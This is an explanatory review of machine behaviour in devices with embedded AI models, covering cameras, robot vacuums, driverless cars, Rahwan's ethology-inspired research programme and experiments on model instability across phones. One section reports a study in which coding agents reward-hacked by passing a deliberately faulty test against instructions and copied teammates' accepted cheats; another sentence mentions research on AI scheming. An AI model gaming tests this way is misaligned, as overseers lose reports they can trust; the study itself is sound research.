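# Machine behaviour in embedded AI: how models shape the behaviour of the devices they run in

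## Embedded models and the behaviour of devices

Machine behaviour means both what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do in given conditions and the empirical study of what they do. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying these systems much as biologists study animals. Many AI systems run inside physical products such as phones, speakers, cars, robots and medical devices. The AI is only one part of the product, and outsiders usually observe only the product as a whole. How much the AI shapes the product's behaviour matters to anyone who has to test the device, regulate it or detect that an intruder has taken it over.

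A simple example is a home security camera that uploads a video clip whenever its software detects a person. When somebody walks up the garden path, a clip arrives on a server a few seconds later. AI performs only one of the several steps in between.

### From the sensor to the upload

Battery-powered cameras often rely on a cruder sensor than the one that takes the pictures to wake them. According to Tapo's *What is the Wake-up Sensitivity of my battery camera/doorbell?*, the company's battery cameras wake when twin infrared sensors detect a person or animal moving across the detection area, but these sensors may miss something moving straight towards the camera. The AI may therefore never run when a visitor approaches head-on.

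Once the camera is awake, its image sensor measures light, and a series of processing steps turns the measurements into a picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on object detection, gives the usual sequence: demosaicing (filling in the colours that each pixel did not measure), white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, denoising, sharpening and gamma correction. Engineers designed these steps for human viewers. *FreqAdapt* notes that errors can accumulate along the sequence and that the lost information harms later detection. *POS-ISP* (2026) compared object detection on real low-light photographs using a camera's own processing and processing tuned for detection, and the tuned version generally gave better results. How well a device detects objects in a given scene therefore depends partly on processing done before the AI runs.

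The finished picture goes to the model. In draft guidance of January 2025, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a model as "a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction" from new input. In the camera this construct is a long calculation with many thousands of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights. Afterwards pixels go in and a score comes out, say 0.85 for "person". One such run on one input is an inference. (In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) the word also covers the building of a model from data, but engineers mostly mean the single run.)

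An embedded model is a trained model that runs inside a device as one of its components. Some are very small. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) describes person detectors for microcontrollers with a memory budget of hundreds of kilobytes, nearly four orders of magnitude below common smartphone models. Designers often use such a detector to wake a larger model or a power-hungry sensor. Not every smart camera contains its own detector. According to Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion*, newer Nest cameras detect people, animals and moving vehicles on the camera itself, while in an older arrangement video streams to the company's servers, where the more advanced detection happens.

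Ordinary code turns a model's scores into decisions. Frigate, an open-source program that records and analyses video from home cameras, runs on a separate recorder, but its manual sets out the arithmetic unusually clearly. Frigate's *Filters* explains that the program counts any score below a set minimum as zero, takes the median of the object's scores so far, and reports a person only when that median reaches a threshold. Suppose the model returns 0.7, 0.55 and 0.85 on three successive frames, and the owner has set the minimum to 0.6 and the threshold to 0.85. The 0.55 becomes zero and the median is 0.7, so the program reports nobody, although the latest frame scored 0.85. With the same scores but the default minimum of 0.5 and threshold of 0.7, the program keeps the 0.55, the median is again 0.7, and the program reports a person.

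After the model detects an object, more code determines what the device does with the detection. Frigate can reject a "person" whose outline is too large or too wide, which helps when the model mistakes a large tree for a person. A Nest camera with activity zones records only in the zones its owner has enabled, where a small part of a notable object is enough to trigger recording. Some products run a second model after the first. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a service that writes summaries of recorded events, so the summaries may also omit whatever the detector misses.

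A camera's actions can change what its sensor records next. Frigate's *Camera Autotracking* describes motorised cameras that turn to keep a detected person in the middle of the frame. When the camera turns, the whole picture changes at once, so Frigate suspends detection until the scene settles. If the camera zooms in too far, the program can lose track of the person.

An embedded model can also change a camera's behaviour slowly, because the recordings it triggers drain the battery. Google's *Save battery for Nest cameras and doorbells* estimates that a Nest Cam lasts about a month and a half on one charge if it records 20 to 25 events a day, and about seven months if it records two to four. With the automatic battery saver on, a camera at roughly 20% charge records only people and emergencies, limits clips of people to ten seconds, and takes longer to start recording again. A detector that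 mistakes a swaying branch for a person twenty times a day would trigger battery saving months early.

Device behaviour means everything a device does that an observer can record: its actions and messages, their timing, and its use of power and memory. For the camera, this includes the upload, the delay before it, the alert on the owner's phone, and how fast the battery drains.

### Learned behaviour and written rules

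Most links in this chain follow rules that somebody wrote. A basic motion detector might record whenever more than 2% of the pixels change between frames. An engineer chose the 2%, and anyone who reads the code can work out what the detector will do with a given pair of frames. European law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" from its definition of AI, but includes some systems, such as early medical expert systems, that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts.

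A model learns to detect people from labelled examples, not from a written rule about which patterns of pixels make a person. Developers collect pictures, people or other software label them, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels. Human choices about the examples therefore affect what the model detects. In the dataset that Banbury and colleagues built, a depiction of a person does not count as a person by default. Their more carefully labelled training set also leaves out people who fill less than 5% of the image. Those examples give a model no direct guidance about a small figure at the far end of a drive, so its response to one is hard to know without testing it.

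Mistakes in the training data also affect how a device behaves. Banbury and colleagues estimate that 7.8% of the labels are wrong in the previous standard dataset for small models that detect people. When they raised the share of wrong labels in training from 6.8% to 15%, accuracy fell slightly, by 0.5% for their largest model and by 1.3% for their smallest, which is the kind that fits into cheap devices.

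Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* warns camera owners that a dog printed on a T-shirt may set off an animal alert, that the camera may mistake a crawling person for a pet, and that it has trouble telling close relatives apart. It is unlikely that a programmer wrote a rule classifying crawling people as pets. Google's *Ask a Techspert* gives two reasons for its cameras' errors. The cameras have only a two-dimensional image of a three-dimensional scene, and so little happens on doorsteps that examples of real activity are scarce.

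A model can make such errors without any chance being involved. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The FDA's examples are a look-up table, a decision tree and a complex classifier. A frozen person detector can also be locked, because it is a fixed function that gives the same score whenever it receives the same pixels.

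An embedded model can surprise its makers because they have tested it on so few of its possible inputs. A grey picture of 96 by 96 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^9216 different values, a number with more than 22,000 digits. Most of those pictures are speckle that no camera will ever produce, but the rest are still far too many to test. The *Wake Vision* test set has 55,762 images. The model gives a definite output for every other picture too, but nobody has checked those outputs. Reading the program does not help much. Rahwan and colleagues observe that even someone with the source code or model structure may be unable to predict the output.

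A fixed function can also look erratic from outside. Two consecutive frames of an empty porch differ slightly, if only because of sensor noise. If the score is near the threshold, the camera may report a person in one frame and nobody in the next. With a frozen detector like this one, the variation comes from the input and from the system around the model. Some AI systems do draw random numbers when they run, and testing those requires repeated trials on the same input.

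### How the behaviour can change after sale

A camera that ships with a thoroughly tested model may behave differently two years later, for four main reasons.

A device's inputs may change while its model stays the same. For example, the owner may move a camera to face the street, snow may cover the lawn, or a lamp may fail. Engineers call it drift when the inputs, or their relation to the right answers, change gradually after deployment.

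A manufacturer may send out a new model, and regulators of medical devices have had to decide which of these changes to allow without a fresh review. When the FDA wrote its 2019 paper, the AI software it had authorised typically had locked algorithms. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can first describe planned changes and the tests they must pass, then make them without a new submission each time. The plan may cover both manual and automatic changes.

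Converting a model to run on a device can also change the device's behaviour, though less visibly. In quantization, the manufacturer keeps the trained model but stores and computes its numbers at lower precision, often as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so that it runs faster or fits a cheaper chip. The converted model only approximates the original function. A score of 0.702 might become 0.697, which changes what the device does only if its threshold lies between the two, for example at 0.7.

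Finally, the device may learn in use. Nest cameras learn the usual background of a scene and look for changes. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* says that owners can teach the camera the faces of people they know and that recognition becomes more accurate over time. This need not involve retraining the model. The camera compares a numerical print of each new face with a library, which can grow while the model that computes the prints stays unchanged. A product can count as AI under European law without this kind of learning, which the European Commission treats as optional.

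Replaying an old recording through the device helps to tell these cases apart. If only the inputs have changed, the old video still produces the old scores, but it may not if the model has been replaced, converted or changed by learning on the device. An investigator would also have to restore the old settings, since a different threshold or a low battery changes what the camera does even if the model is the same.

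### The claim about devices and their monitors

Security researchers use statistical descriptions of a device's usual behaviour, called behavioural fingerprints, to identify the device or detect changes in its behaviour. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2020; published by the IEEE in 2021) reviews these methods. To detect changes, a monitor records normal behaviour as a baseline, compares new observations with it, and flags an anomaly when the difference is large enough. The cause might be an attack or a failing part.

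Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues discuss embedded models in three sentences, as the last of their survey's ten future challenges. They write that devices now usually include embedded models for particular tasks. They say these models "have their own behavior", which "influences the general device behavior", so understanding them is critical for identifying the device's behaviour and its anomalies. The passage's only citation is to *Machine behaviour* (reference 212), the 2019 *Nature* article by Rahwan and colleagues.

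That citation carries less weight than its position suggests. Rahwan and colleagues wrote a review that calls for a research programme. It supports the idea that a model has behaviour worth studying in its own right, but it is not a measurement of what embedded models do to device monitoring, and Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues add no experiment of their own in the passage. The claim is plausible, and it needs evidence from elsewhere. It is also really several claims, which could turn out differently:

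1. A model's behaviour depends on the device around it.
2. The model changes what the device does as a whole.
3. A monitor that ignores the model will misjudge the device.

Claim 1 does not appear in the survey's wording, but it matters because, if a model behaved identically everywhere, a laboratory could study it once on a server and apply the results to every product that contains it. There are theoretical grounds to doubt that models behave this way, since Rahwan and colleagues argue that what a driverless car does depends on its perception and steering as well as on its driving algorithm. The most direct evidence comes from controlled experiments that hold the model constant and vary the hardware, the signal processing or the number format. One of these, *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020), found that 14–17% of images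 were classified differently on different phones.

Claim 2 is true of the camera almost by definition, since the camera uploads when the model detects someone. The open questions are how large the model's influence is and which parts of the device's behaviour it affects. Other components can reduce the effect of a model's errors, as Frigate's median does with a single bad frame, or increase it, as a motorised camera does when it turns towards a shadow. Tests of whole devices can show which happens, especially closed-loop tests, in which the device's actions change what it senses next. Measurements of power, timing and network traffic can show whether an outsider could detect traces of the model. Crash investigations, recalls and incident reports show effects under real conditions, but they seldom allow a clean comparison with the same device running a different model.

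Claim 3 is the most demanding, and it does not follow from the other two. A monitor that builds its baseline while the model is running already accounts for the model's ordinary effects, even if it has no information about the model. Problems should start when the model's behaviour shifts. If a Nest Cam is moved from a quiet scene to a busy street, Google's figures suggest that its recorded events could rise at least fivefold, from two to four a day to 20 or more. A monitor might well flag that rise as an intrusion, even though no attacker is involved. A monitor could also miss a real failure, because traffic could look normal even after a detector has stopped recognising people in dark coats. Detection studies test this claim most directly, provided that they use devices with working models and, ideally, compare a monitor that has information about the model with one that does not.

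## The proposal to study machines as animals are studied

The article that Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues cite for their claim about embedded models appeared in *Nature* in April 2019. Iyad Rahwan, a computational social scientist, wrote it with 22 co-authors from fields including robotics, economics and evolutionary biology. *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quanta Magazine interview with Rahwan, traces the idea to a conversation in October 2017. Rahwan was a friend of Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, and wondered why Couzin was not studying online bots and why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. Couzin became a co-author of the article.

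### Why observe machines

Rahwan and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's 1969 question of whether there could be a science of artificial objects to match the science of natural ones. They propose to study intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors" with their own patterns of behaviour. They include any algorithm that makes decisions, however simple, so a camera's person detector could qualify.

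Part of their case is that such algorithms are now everywhere, ranking news, setting prices, deciding on loans, driving cars and mapping people's homes, and that their combined effect on society is hard to foresee. The more important point for devices is that people often can't predict what a system will do from its source code. A short training program can produce a very complex model. A system may change its own surroundings and then respond to the change. Even where a mathematical solution exists, it may be too long for anybody to follow. Companies also keep code, models and training data secret, so outsiders often see only inputs and outputs. Publishing this material would solve only the last of these problems.

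Rahwan and colleagues also object that the engineers and computer scientists who build AI systems do most of the research on how those systems behave. These builders rarely have formal training in experimental method, sampling or causal inference from observation. Behavioural scientists more often have that training, but they are less able to judge the AI. Builders also tend to ask the narrower question of whether a system reaches a target score. In the interview, Rahwan imagines that driverless cars have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, and that one carmaker's vehicles kill far fewer passengers than the others but twice as many pedestrians. Every car might pass its benchmarks, and people would notice the pattern only if they compared who each carmaker's vehicles kill.

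The method is for machines whose behaviour does not follow completely from their design. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that a washing machine has behaviour, but an uninteresting kind, because engineers can largely predict its functions and malfunctions from its design. A device with an embedded model probably does qualify, since its makers can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Even a washing machine might qualify if a trained model chose the cycle from a picture of the laundry.

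### Four questions about a robot vacuum

Nikolaas Tinbergen shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. In 1963 he separated four questions about any behaviour: what triggers and produces it now (mechanism), how the individual acquired it (development), what consequences help it persist (function), and what its longer history is (evolution). The answers complement each other. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a bird's song, which needs both learning and evolutionary history for a complete explanation.

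They adapt the four questions to machines in general terms. An example shows what the answers might look like for a device. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner uses a camera and an embedded model to avoid loose cables, and its owner notices that it always leaves a strip of dust beside a rug with a thin black border.

From a few centimetres above the floor, the border might look like a dark line, and the model might give it a score of 0.6 for "cable". If the navigation code treats any score above 0.5 as an obstacle, it would keep the wheels five centimetres away. To test this, an investigator could cover the border with plain tape and run the vacuum again. If the vacuum then cleans the strip, the border was part of the cause.

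The tape might make no difference, however, and development could explain why. After its first few runs, the vacuum may have stored the border on its map as a permanent obstacle, and then the strip will remain until the owner erases the map. Development also includes what happened before the sale. The training pictures may have shown many cables on bare floors and hardly any rugs with borders. An engineer may also have lowered the threshold in a recent update.

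The function of an animal's behaviour is how it contributes to survival and reproduction. When Rahwan and colleagues apply the idea to machines, they look at who benefits from the behaviour, and at whether developers copy it and customers buy it. A robot vacuum that swallows a phone charger stops working, and its owner may return it, but few owners return a vacuum because it left a strip of dust. An overcautious model may therefore cost the manufacturer less than one that looks accurate but sometimes misses a cable.

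The evolutionary answer is that the designers may have adapted a network that other engineers built for photographs taken at standing height, where thin dark lines on the floor seldom mattered. Rahwan and colleagues call this kind of influence path dependence, and note that early choices about microprocessors still affect computing. An older vacuum that bumped into things and turned round would have cleaned the strip.

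Each answer helps in choosing a remedy. The mechanism suggests a brighter lamp, and the development suggests training on more pictures of rugs. The function implies that raising the threshold would cause the device to swallow chargers again, which the manufacturer may consider worse.

The line between function and evolution is less clear for machines than for animals. Rahwan and colleagues discuss market incentives under function in their text but list them under evolution in their summary diagram. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which adapts the same questions for people who study the inner workings of AI models, also puts incentives under evolution. In practice, answering either question requires records of sales and design decisions, which outsiders rarely have. They can make more progress on mechanism, which they can study with one vacuum and a roll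 of tape.

### Scales and designs

Researchers can ask these questions at three scales: individual machines, collectives of machines, and hybrid systems of machines and people. For individual machines, Rahwan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of study. A within-machine study compares one machine's behaviour across conditions, and a between-machine study compares different machines in the same condition.

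A within-machine study of the vacuum could test whether the lighting matters. The investigator would run it twenty times in one room, ten times with the lamp on and ten with it off, in random order, and measure the width of the dusty strip after each run. Every run would have to start with a full battery and an empty map, since the battery charge or a saved map could change the route. Any consistent difference in width would then be due to the light.

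A between-machine study could test five brands of robot vacuum in the same room with the same rug. This would show which ones leave dust behind, but not why, because the brands differ in camera, model, navigation code and wheels all at once. Rahwan and colleagues suggest comparing how different autonomous vehicles overtake, or how different search-and-rescue drones forage, and both comparisons would have the same weakness.

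Within-machine and between-machine studies are harder to tell apart when a model is embedded in a device, because either the model or the device can count as the machine. Cidon and colleagues ran one image classifier on several phones, which is a within-machine study if the machine is the classifier and a between-machine study if it is the phone. The label matters less than keeping everything else constant. To separate the model's influence from the device's, an investigator would ideally run every model on every device. With three models and three vacuums, testing all nine combinations would show whether a model that works well in one vacuum also works well in the others.

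At the collective scale, researchers might study two robot vacuums that share a flat. Each could record the other as furniture and avoid an empty patch of floor for weeks. Neither would do this alone, so testing a single vacuum would not reveal it. Rahwan gave Quanta Magazine a similar hypothetical example, in which cars signal to one another to prevent traffic jams while each car learns from its own experience. The two processes might combine into a pattern that nobody programmed.

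A hybrid study would include the household. People who own a robot vacuum may pick up cables before they start it, so the vacuum meets fewer cables than its designers expected. If the company then trains its next model on pictures from these homes, that model will learn from floors that people cleared for the old one. Rahwan and colleagues think such feedback loops between people and machines urgently need study outside the laboratory.

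### Driverless cars

Rahwan and colleagues discuss driverless cars in more detail than any other physical device. How a car changes lanes, overtakes or signals to a pedestrian depends on its driving algorithm, but also on how finely and accurately it detects and classifies objects and how quickly and precisely it steers. Two cars with identical driving software could therefore behave differently if one had a blurrier camera or slower steering.

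This supports the first of the three claims about embedded models only in principle. Rahwan and colleagues do not estimate how much of the behaviour comes from the hardware, and a tester would need to know that before relying on results from a different car.

They also remark that changes can spread more widely among cars than among animals, most of which inherit traits once, from two parents. Carmakers can share software libraries and training data across the industry, and a software update can spread a "mutation" in one car's behaviour to millions of others at once. Patents and privacy laws may slow this down. Market pressure may influence which changes spread, since cars that do not put their own passengers first may sell less well unless regulators intervene.

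This difference from biology affects how to sample. A hundred birds vary in their genes and upbringing, while a hundred cars with the same software version share one driving policy but differ in wear, sensors and surroundings. Watching the cars is useful for studying those differences, but it provides little information about how the next version will drive. An update could also make every car in a fleet depart from its baseline on the same day, whereas an intruder who broke into one car would affect only that car.

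### Objections

One objection, which Rahwan attributes to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, is that talk of machine behaviour implies that machines have agency and lets the people behind them escape responsibility. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2019) describes AI systems as artefacts and holds that law still rests on persuading humans to behave in certain ways. Rahwan and colleagues reply that studying machines' behaviour does not imply that they have independent agency or moral responsibility. If a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible, but it is still useful to study when dogs bite. Rahwan adds in the interview that scientists study the behaviour of single-celled organisms without crediting them with free will.

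That reply works for the method, but the wording of the proposal can still be criticized. Rahwan also says in the interview that machines increasingly "have agency", and the *Nature* article calls them actors. The comparison with dogs understates the case for holding manufacturers responsible, because manufacturers, unlike dog owners, design their products and can update them overnight.

Another worry is that researchers who concentrate on the machine may neglect the data that formed it. Rahwan and colleagues accept that no behaviour is fully separable from the data behind it, and they recommend observing machines in many different environments. This answers only part of the objection. Running the vacuum in fifty homes would show that it avoids dark borders, but not that its training set lacked rugs. To find that out, researchers have to inspect the training set or train another model on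 different pictures. Such work fits within Tinbergen's question about development, but researchers need the company to give them access.

Comparisons with animals also invite people to read too much into a machine. Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines as if they were people or animals. Animal research shows how easily observers can make this kind of mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in recent research on whether AI systems scheme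 against their developers, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague theories.

Animal research also developed safeguards against these mistakes. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recall the zoologist Lloyd Morgan's principle that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour. They also cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against concluding that an ability is absent because a test did not detect it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends studying AI with methods from animal research, with controls for alternative explanations. By Morgan's principle, an owner should not describe the vacuum as afraid of the rug when a cable score of 0.6 explains its route.

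*Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon* (2021) criticises the biological comparison and cites the *Nature* article as an example. It interprets Simon as saying that people need to study artefacts as designed things, which sets such work apart from natural science. If this reading is right, Rahwan and colleagues start from Simon and then go in nearly the opposite direction. The conflict is smaller in practice. Explaining the function of the vacuum's caution requires mentioning what its designers wanted, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms, unlike animals, have a designer with an objective. But the biological vocabulary may lead researchers to infer a purpose from behaviour when they could ask the engineer.

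A more practical objection is that engineers can open a machine, so they don't need to watch it from outside. Rahwan and colleagues concede that AI systems are easier to dissect and modify than most living things. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reply with an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Someone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. Observers have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute.

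Their more detailed example concerns weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark with an electric field and adjust that field when another fish comes near. Researchers first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Watching the fish hunt showed them that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. An engineer who opened the vacuum's model and fed it standard photographs of cables could miss the rug for the same reason. Engineers can observe a device to learn which inputs to investigate, then dissect its model to see how it processes them. People outside the company may only be able to observe the device, because they cannot open the model.

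Finally, the proposal may only rename existing work, an objection with considerable merit. *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026) lists a British society for AI and the "simulation of behaviour" that dates from 1964, and a conference series on adaptive behaviour in animals and artificial agents that has run since 1990. Jenkinson (2021) describes "robot-psychology" experiments on Braitenberg vehicles, simple robots whose outputs depend directly on their inputs but whose behaviour becomes more complex once they move through an environment. Rahwan and colleagues also mention human factors and safety engineering among the fields that were already raising concerns, and cite a 1981 lecture by the computer scientist Robin Milner with "machine-behaviour" in its title.

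Rahwan largely accepts the point, and told Quanta Magazine that the group had labelled a field more than invented one. Rahwan thinks a name makes the work respectable to economists and psychologists who might otherwise ignore machines. The example of the carmaker and the pedestrians fits this account, because road-safety statisticians already count pedestrians and passengers separately. Comparing manufacturers still requires somebody outside the company with the data and the training, and a new name might help to attract such people.

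### What became of the proposal

Since 2019 many researchers have taken up the idea, mostly to study large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it carry out tasks in many steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools, past interactions and surroundings as well as on the model. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but does not fully determine it. They credit Rahwan and colleagues with the call to study AI empirically, but say that article and similar ones mostly propose a research programme, and they set out to organise the findings since.

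*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a draft that grew out of a 2025 workshop, has a wider programme. It covers assessing AI with methods from the social sciences, using AI to study people, and the interaction between the two. One method, taken from economics, is to offer an AI system a series of choices, such as how to divide a sum of money, and work out what goal the system acts as if it were pursuing. The same method could estimate how much dust a robot vacuum will leave to avoid one cable. The draft cautions that such an estimate holds only for the situations tested.

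Cherep and colleagues focus on the problem that systems can earn the same score by behaving differently. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and the size of the discount is not enough to tell which method each used. They state the problem formally. Let π₁ and π₂ be policies (rules for choosing actions), M the score, and φ another property that matters, such as robustness. If M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), then φ cannot be determined from the score. A behavioural test adds a measurement B, taken from the sequence of actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For example, suppose two vacuums each clean 95% of a lit room, but only one needs light to navigate. Their scores are equal, but running them in the dark would show which one needs light.

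Friedman and Duede apply the idea to interpretability research, which tries to explain AI models from their internal workings. Some researchers in this field look inside language models for states that resemble beliefs or intentions. Friedman and Duede argue that the usual tools cannot tell belief from acceptance, which means treating a statement as true for practical purposes. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the stakes or the evidence and watching what happens, so researchers have to observe behaviour in several contexts.

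### An experiment on teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what the behavioural approach can achieve with good experimental control. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. He counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

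Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A further experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

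When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents identical code and changed only the accompanying record. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

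Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Agents could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours and some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others. In the networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

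Fourteen of the 17 experiments are within-machine research, since they used a single OpenAI model whose weights never changed. A test of that model working alone would have suggested a cheating rate of about 7%, far below its rate in a team with an accepted cheat on record. The other three experiments add a between-machine comparison. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that most experiments began with a planted cheat. The agents were also pure software. The experiments changed text that the agents could read, so they do not show how changing a lens, a chip or a motor would affect behaviour.

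### Physical devices in this literature

The definitions in these works usually include devices, but the evidence rarely comes from studying devices. Rahwan and colleagues mention cars, drones, swarming microrobots and household machines, and cite a 2011 study called *Robot vacuum cleaner personality and behavior*. *AI Behavioral Science* defines AI broadly enough to include robots and even clocks, but its discussion of assessment mentions delivery machines and driverless cars only briefly. Zhang and colleagues say their questions extend to AI with a physical body, though much of the research they build on concerns language models. Friedman and Duede treat a conversation as a language model's environment. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents do into 10 actions and 120 detailed categories, and tests the scheme on agents that solve mathematics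 problems and repair software.

Cherep and colleagues exclude many embedded models by definition. They call image classifiers "static" because these turn an input into an output and a human then decides what to do. They reserve "behavioural" for systems that make a series of decisions in a changing environment, which includes many robots. A person detector on its own would be static, but a motorised camera that turns to follow whatever the detector finds would be behavioural, since each decision changes the next picture and no human decides in between. The same model can therefore count as static or behavioural, depending on the device that contains it.

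Two studies of robot control that Cherep and colleagues describe come closest to embedded AI. Seyde and colleagues (2021) restricted a controller to switching each motor fully on or fully off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but the scores do not reflect the damage that this switching can do to real motors. Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared walking controllers that had learned by trial and error with a simple oscillator that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores the sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, or moved the controllers from simulation to a real robot, the learned controllers performed much worse, while the oscillator kept working.

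## Controlled experiments: one model in different devices and formats

An experimenter can test whether a model's behaviour depends on the device around it by keeping the weights fixed and changing one other thing at a time. Cidon and colleagues did this with a set of phones in 2020 and found that image handling affected the model's behaviour considerably, while the processor had almost no effect. Later experiments have varied the number format, the conversion software and the chip, with conflicting results on the chip's effect.

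### Five phones in front of a screen

Cidon and colleagues mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and phones from LG, HTC and Motorola in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The phones faced a computer screen that showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app triggered each camera while the intended picture was displayed. The phones took 68,125 photographs across five viewing angles. A single copy of MobileNetV2, an image classifier small enough for phones, labelled all of them, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

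The classifier's accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59–64%, but on 14–17% of the images it was right for at least one phone and wrong for at least one other. The researchers named this measure instability. For example, the classifier recognised a backpack in the Samsung's photograph but called the same backpack a pillow in the iPhone's.

Instability excludes images that every phone gets wrong, even when the wrong answers differ, because it is hard to say which of two wrong labels is worse. It also depends on how many phones are tested. An image counts as unstable if at least one phone labels it correctly and at least one does not, so adding a sixth phone can raise instability but never lower it.

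Some of the disagreement between phones is noise. The Galaxy S10 took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without anybody touching it, and the classifier labelled the first a bubble and the second a water bottle. But instability was much lower within one phone than between phones, so noise cannot explain most of the disagreement.

### Compression, image processing and the processor

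To look for the cause, Cidon and colleagues tested parts of the chain separately. They saved each raw (unprocessed) photograph from the Samsung and the iPhone as a JPEG at three quality settings. Accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, while instability was 7.6%. When they instead saved the photographs in four file formats, instability was 9.66%, although the versions look almost identical to a person.

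Image processing was harder to isolate because no phone gave full access to its processing chip. The researchers used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins and measured an instability of 14.11%, their largest figure for a single cause. Accuracy was 54.75% with ImageMagick and 49.96% with Photoshop. With only two conditions, instability is the share of images that the model gets right with one program and wrong with the other, so it must have got about 9.5% of the images right only with ImageMagick and about 4.7% right only with Photoshop. Roughly a third of the instability is therefore a net loss of accuracy with Photoshop, which an ordinary accuracy test would have caught.

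To test the effect of the processor and operating system, the researchers had five other phones classify the same stored files through a remote testing service. Instability was only 0.64%. The Huawei and the Xiaomi agreed with each other exactly, as did the Samsung, the Pixel and the Sony. The two groups decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. The instability disappeared with PNG files, so it came from decoding the images rather than running the model.

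These percentages do not add up to 14–17%, and need not, because a borderline image's label can change under several of the treatments. A more serious problem is that converting raw photographs from both phones in exactly the same way removed only 11.5% of the instability on average. It should have removed most of it if processing and compression were the main causes. Cidon and colleagues suggest that the phones may already have processed the "raw" photographs. Differences between lenses and sensors, which the experiment did not test, could also be responsible.

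Retraining helped more. The researchers trained the model with a combined penalty, L = L₀ + αLₛ, where L₀ penalises wrong labels, Lₛ penalises different responses to two versions of a picture, and α sets the balance. When the two versions were matching Samsung and iPhone photographs, instability between those phones fell to 3.91%. Using only ten iPhone photographs per class gave nearly the same result, 4.22%. The paper reports a 75% reduction, apparently measured from the untreated model, but ordinary retraining on Samsung photographs, without the extra penalty, had already reduced instability to 7.22%.

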